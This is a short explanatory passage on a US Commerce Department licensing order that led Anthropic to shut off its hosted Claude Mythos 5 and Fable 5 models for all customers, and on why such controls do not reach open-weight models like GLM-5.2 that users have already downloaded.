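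On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer. The control took effect at once but reached far more people than intended, including American defenders. The directive would have had no effect on the copies of GLM-5.2 that users downloaded that month. Chip controls can still slow the development of such a model's successors, as DeepSeek's shortage of Huawei chips suggests, but they do not affect weights already in circulation.
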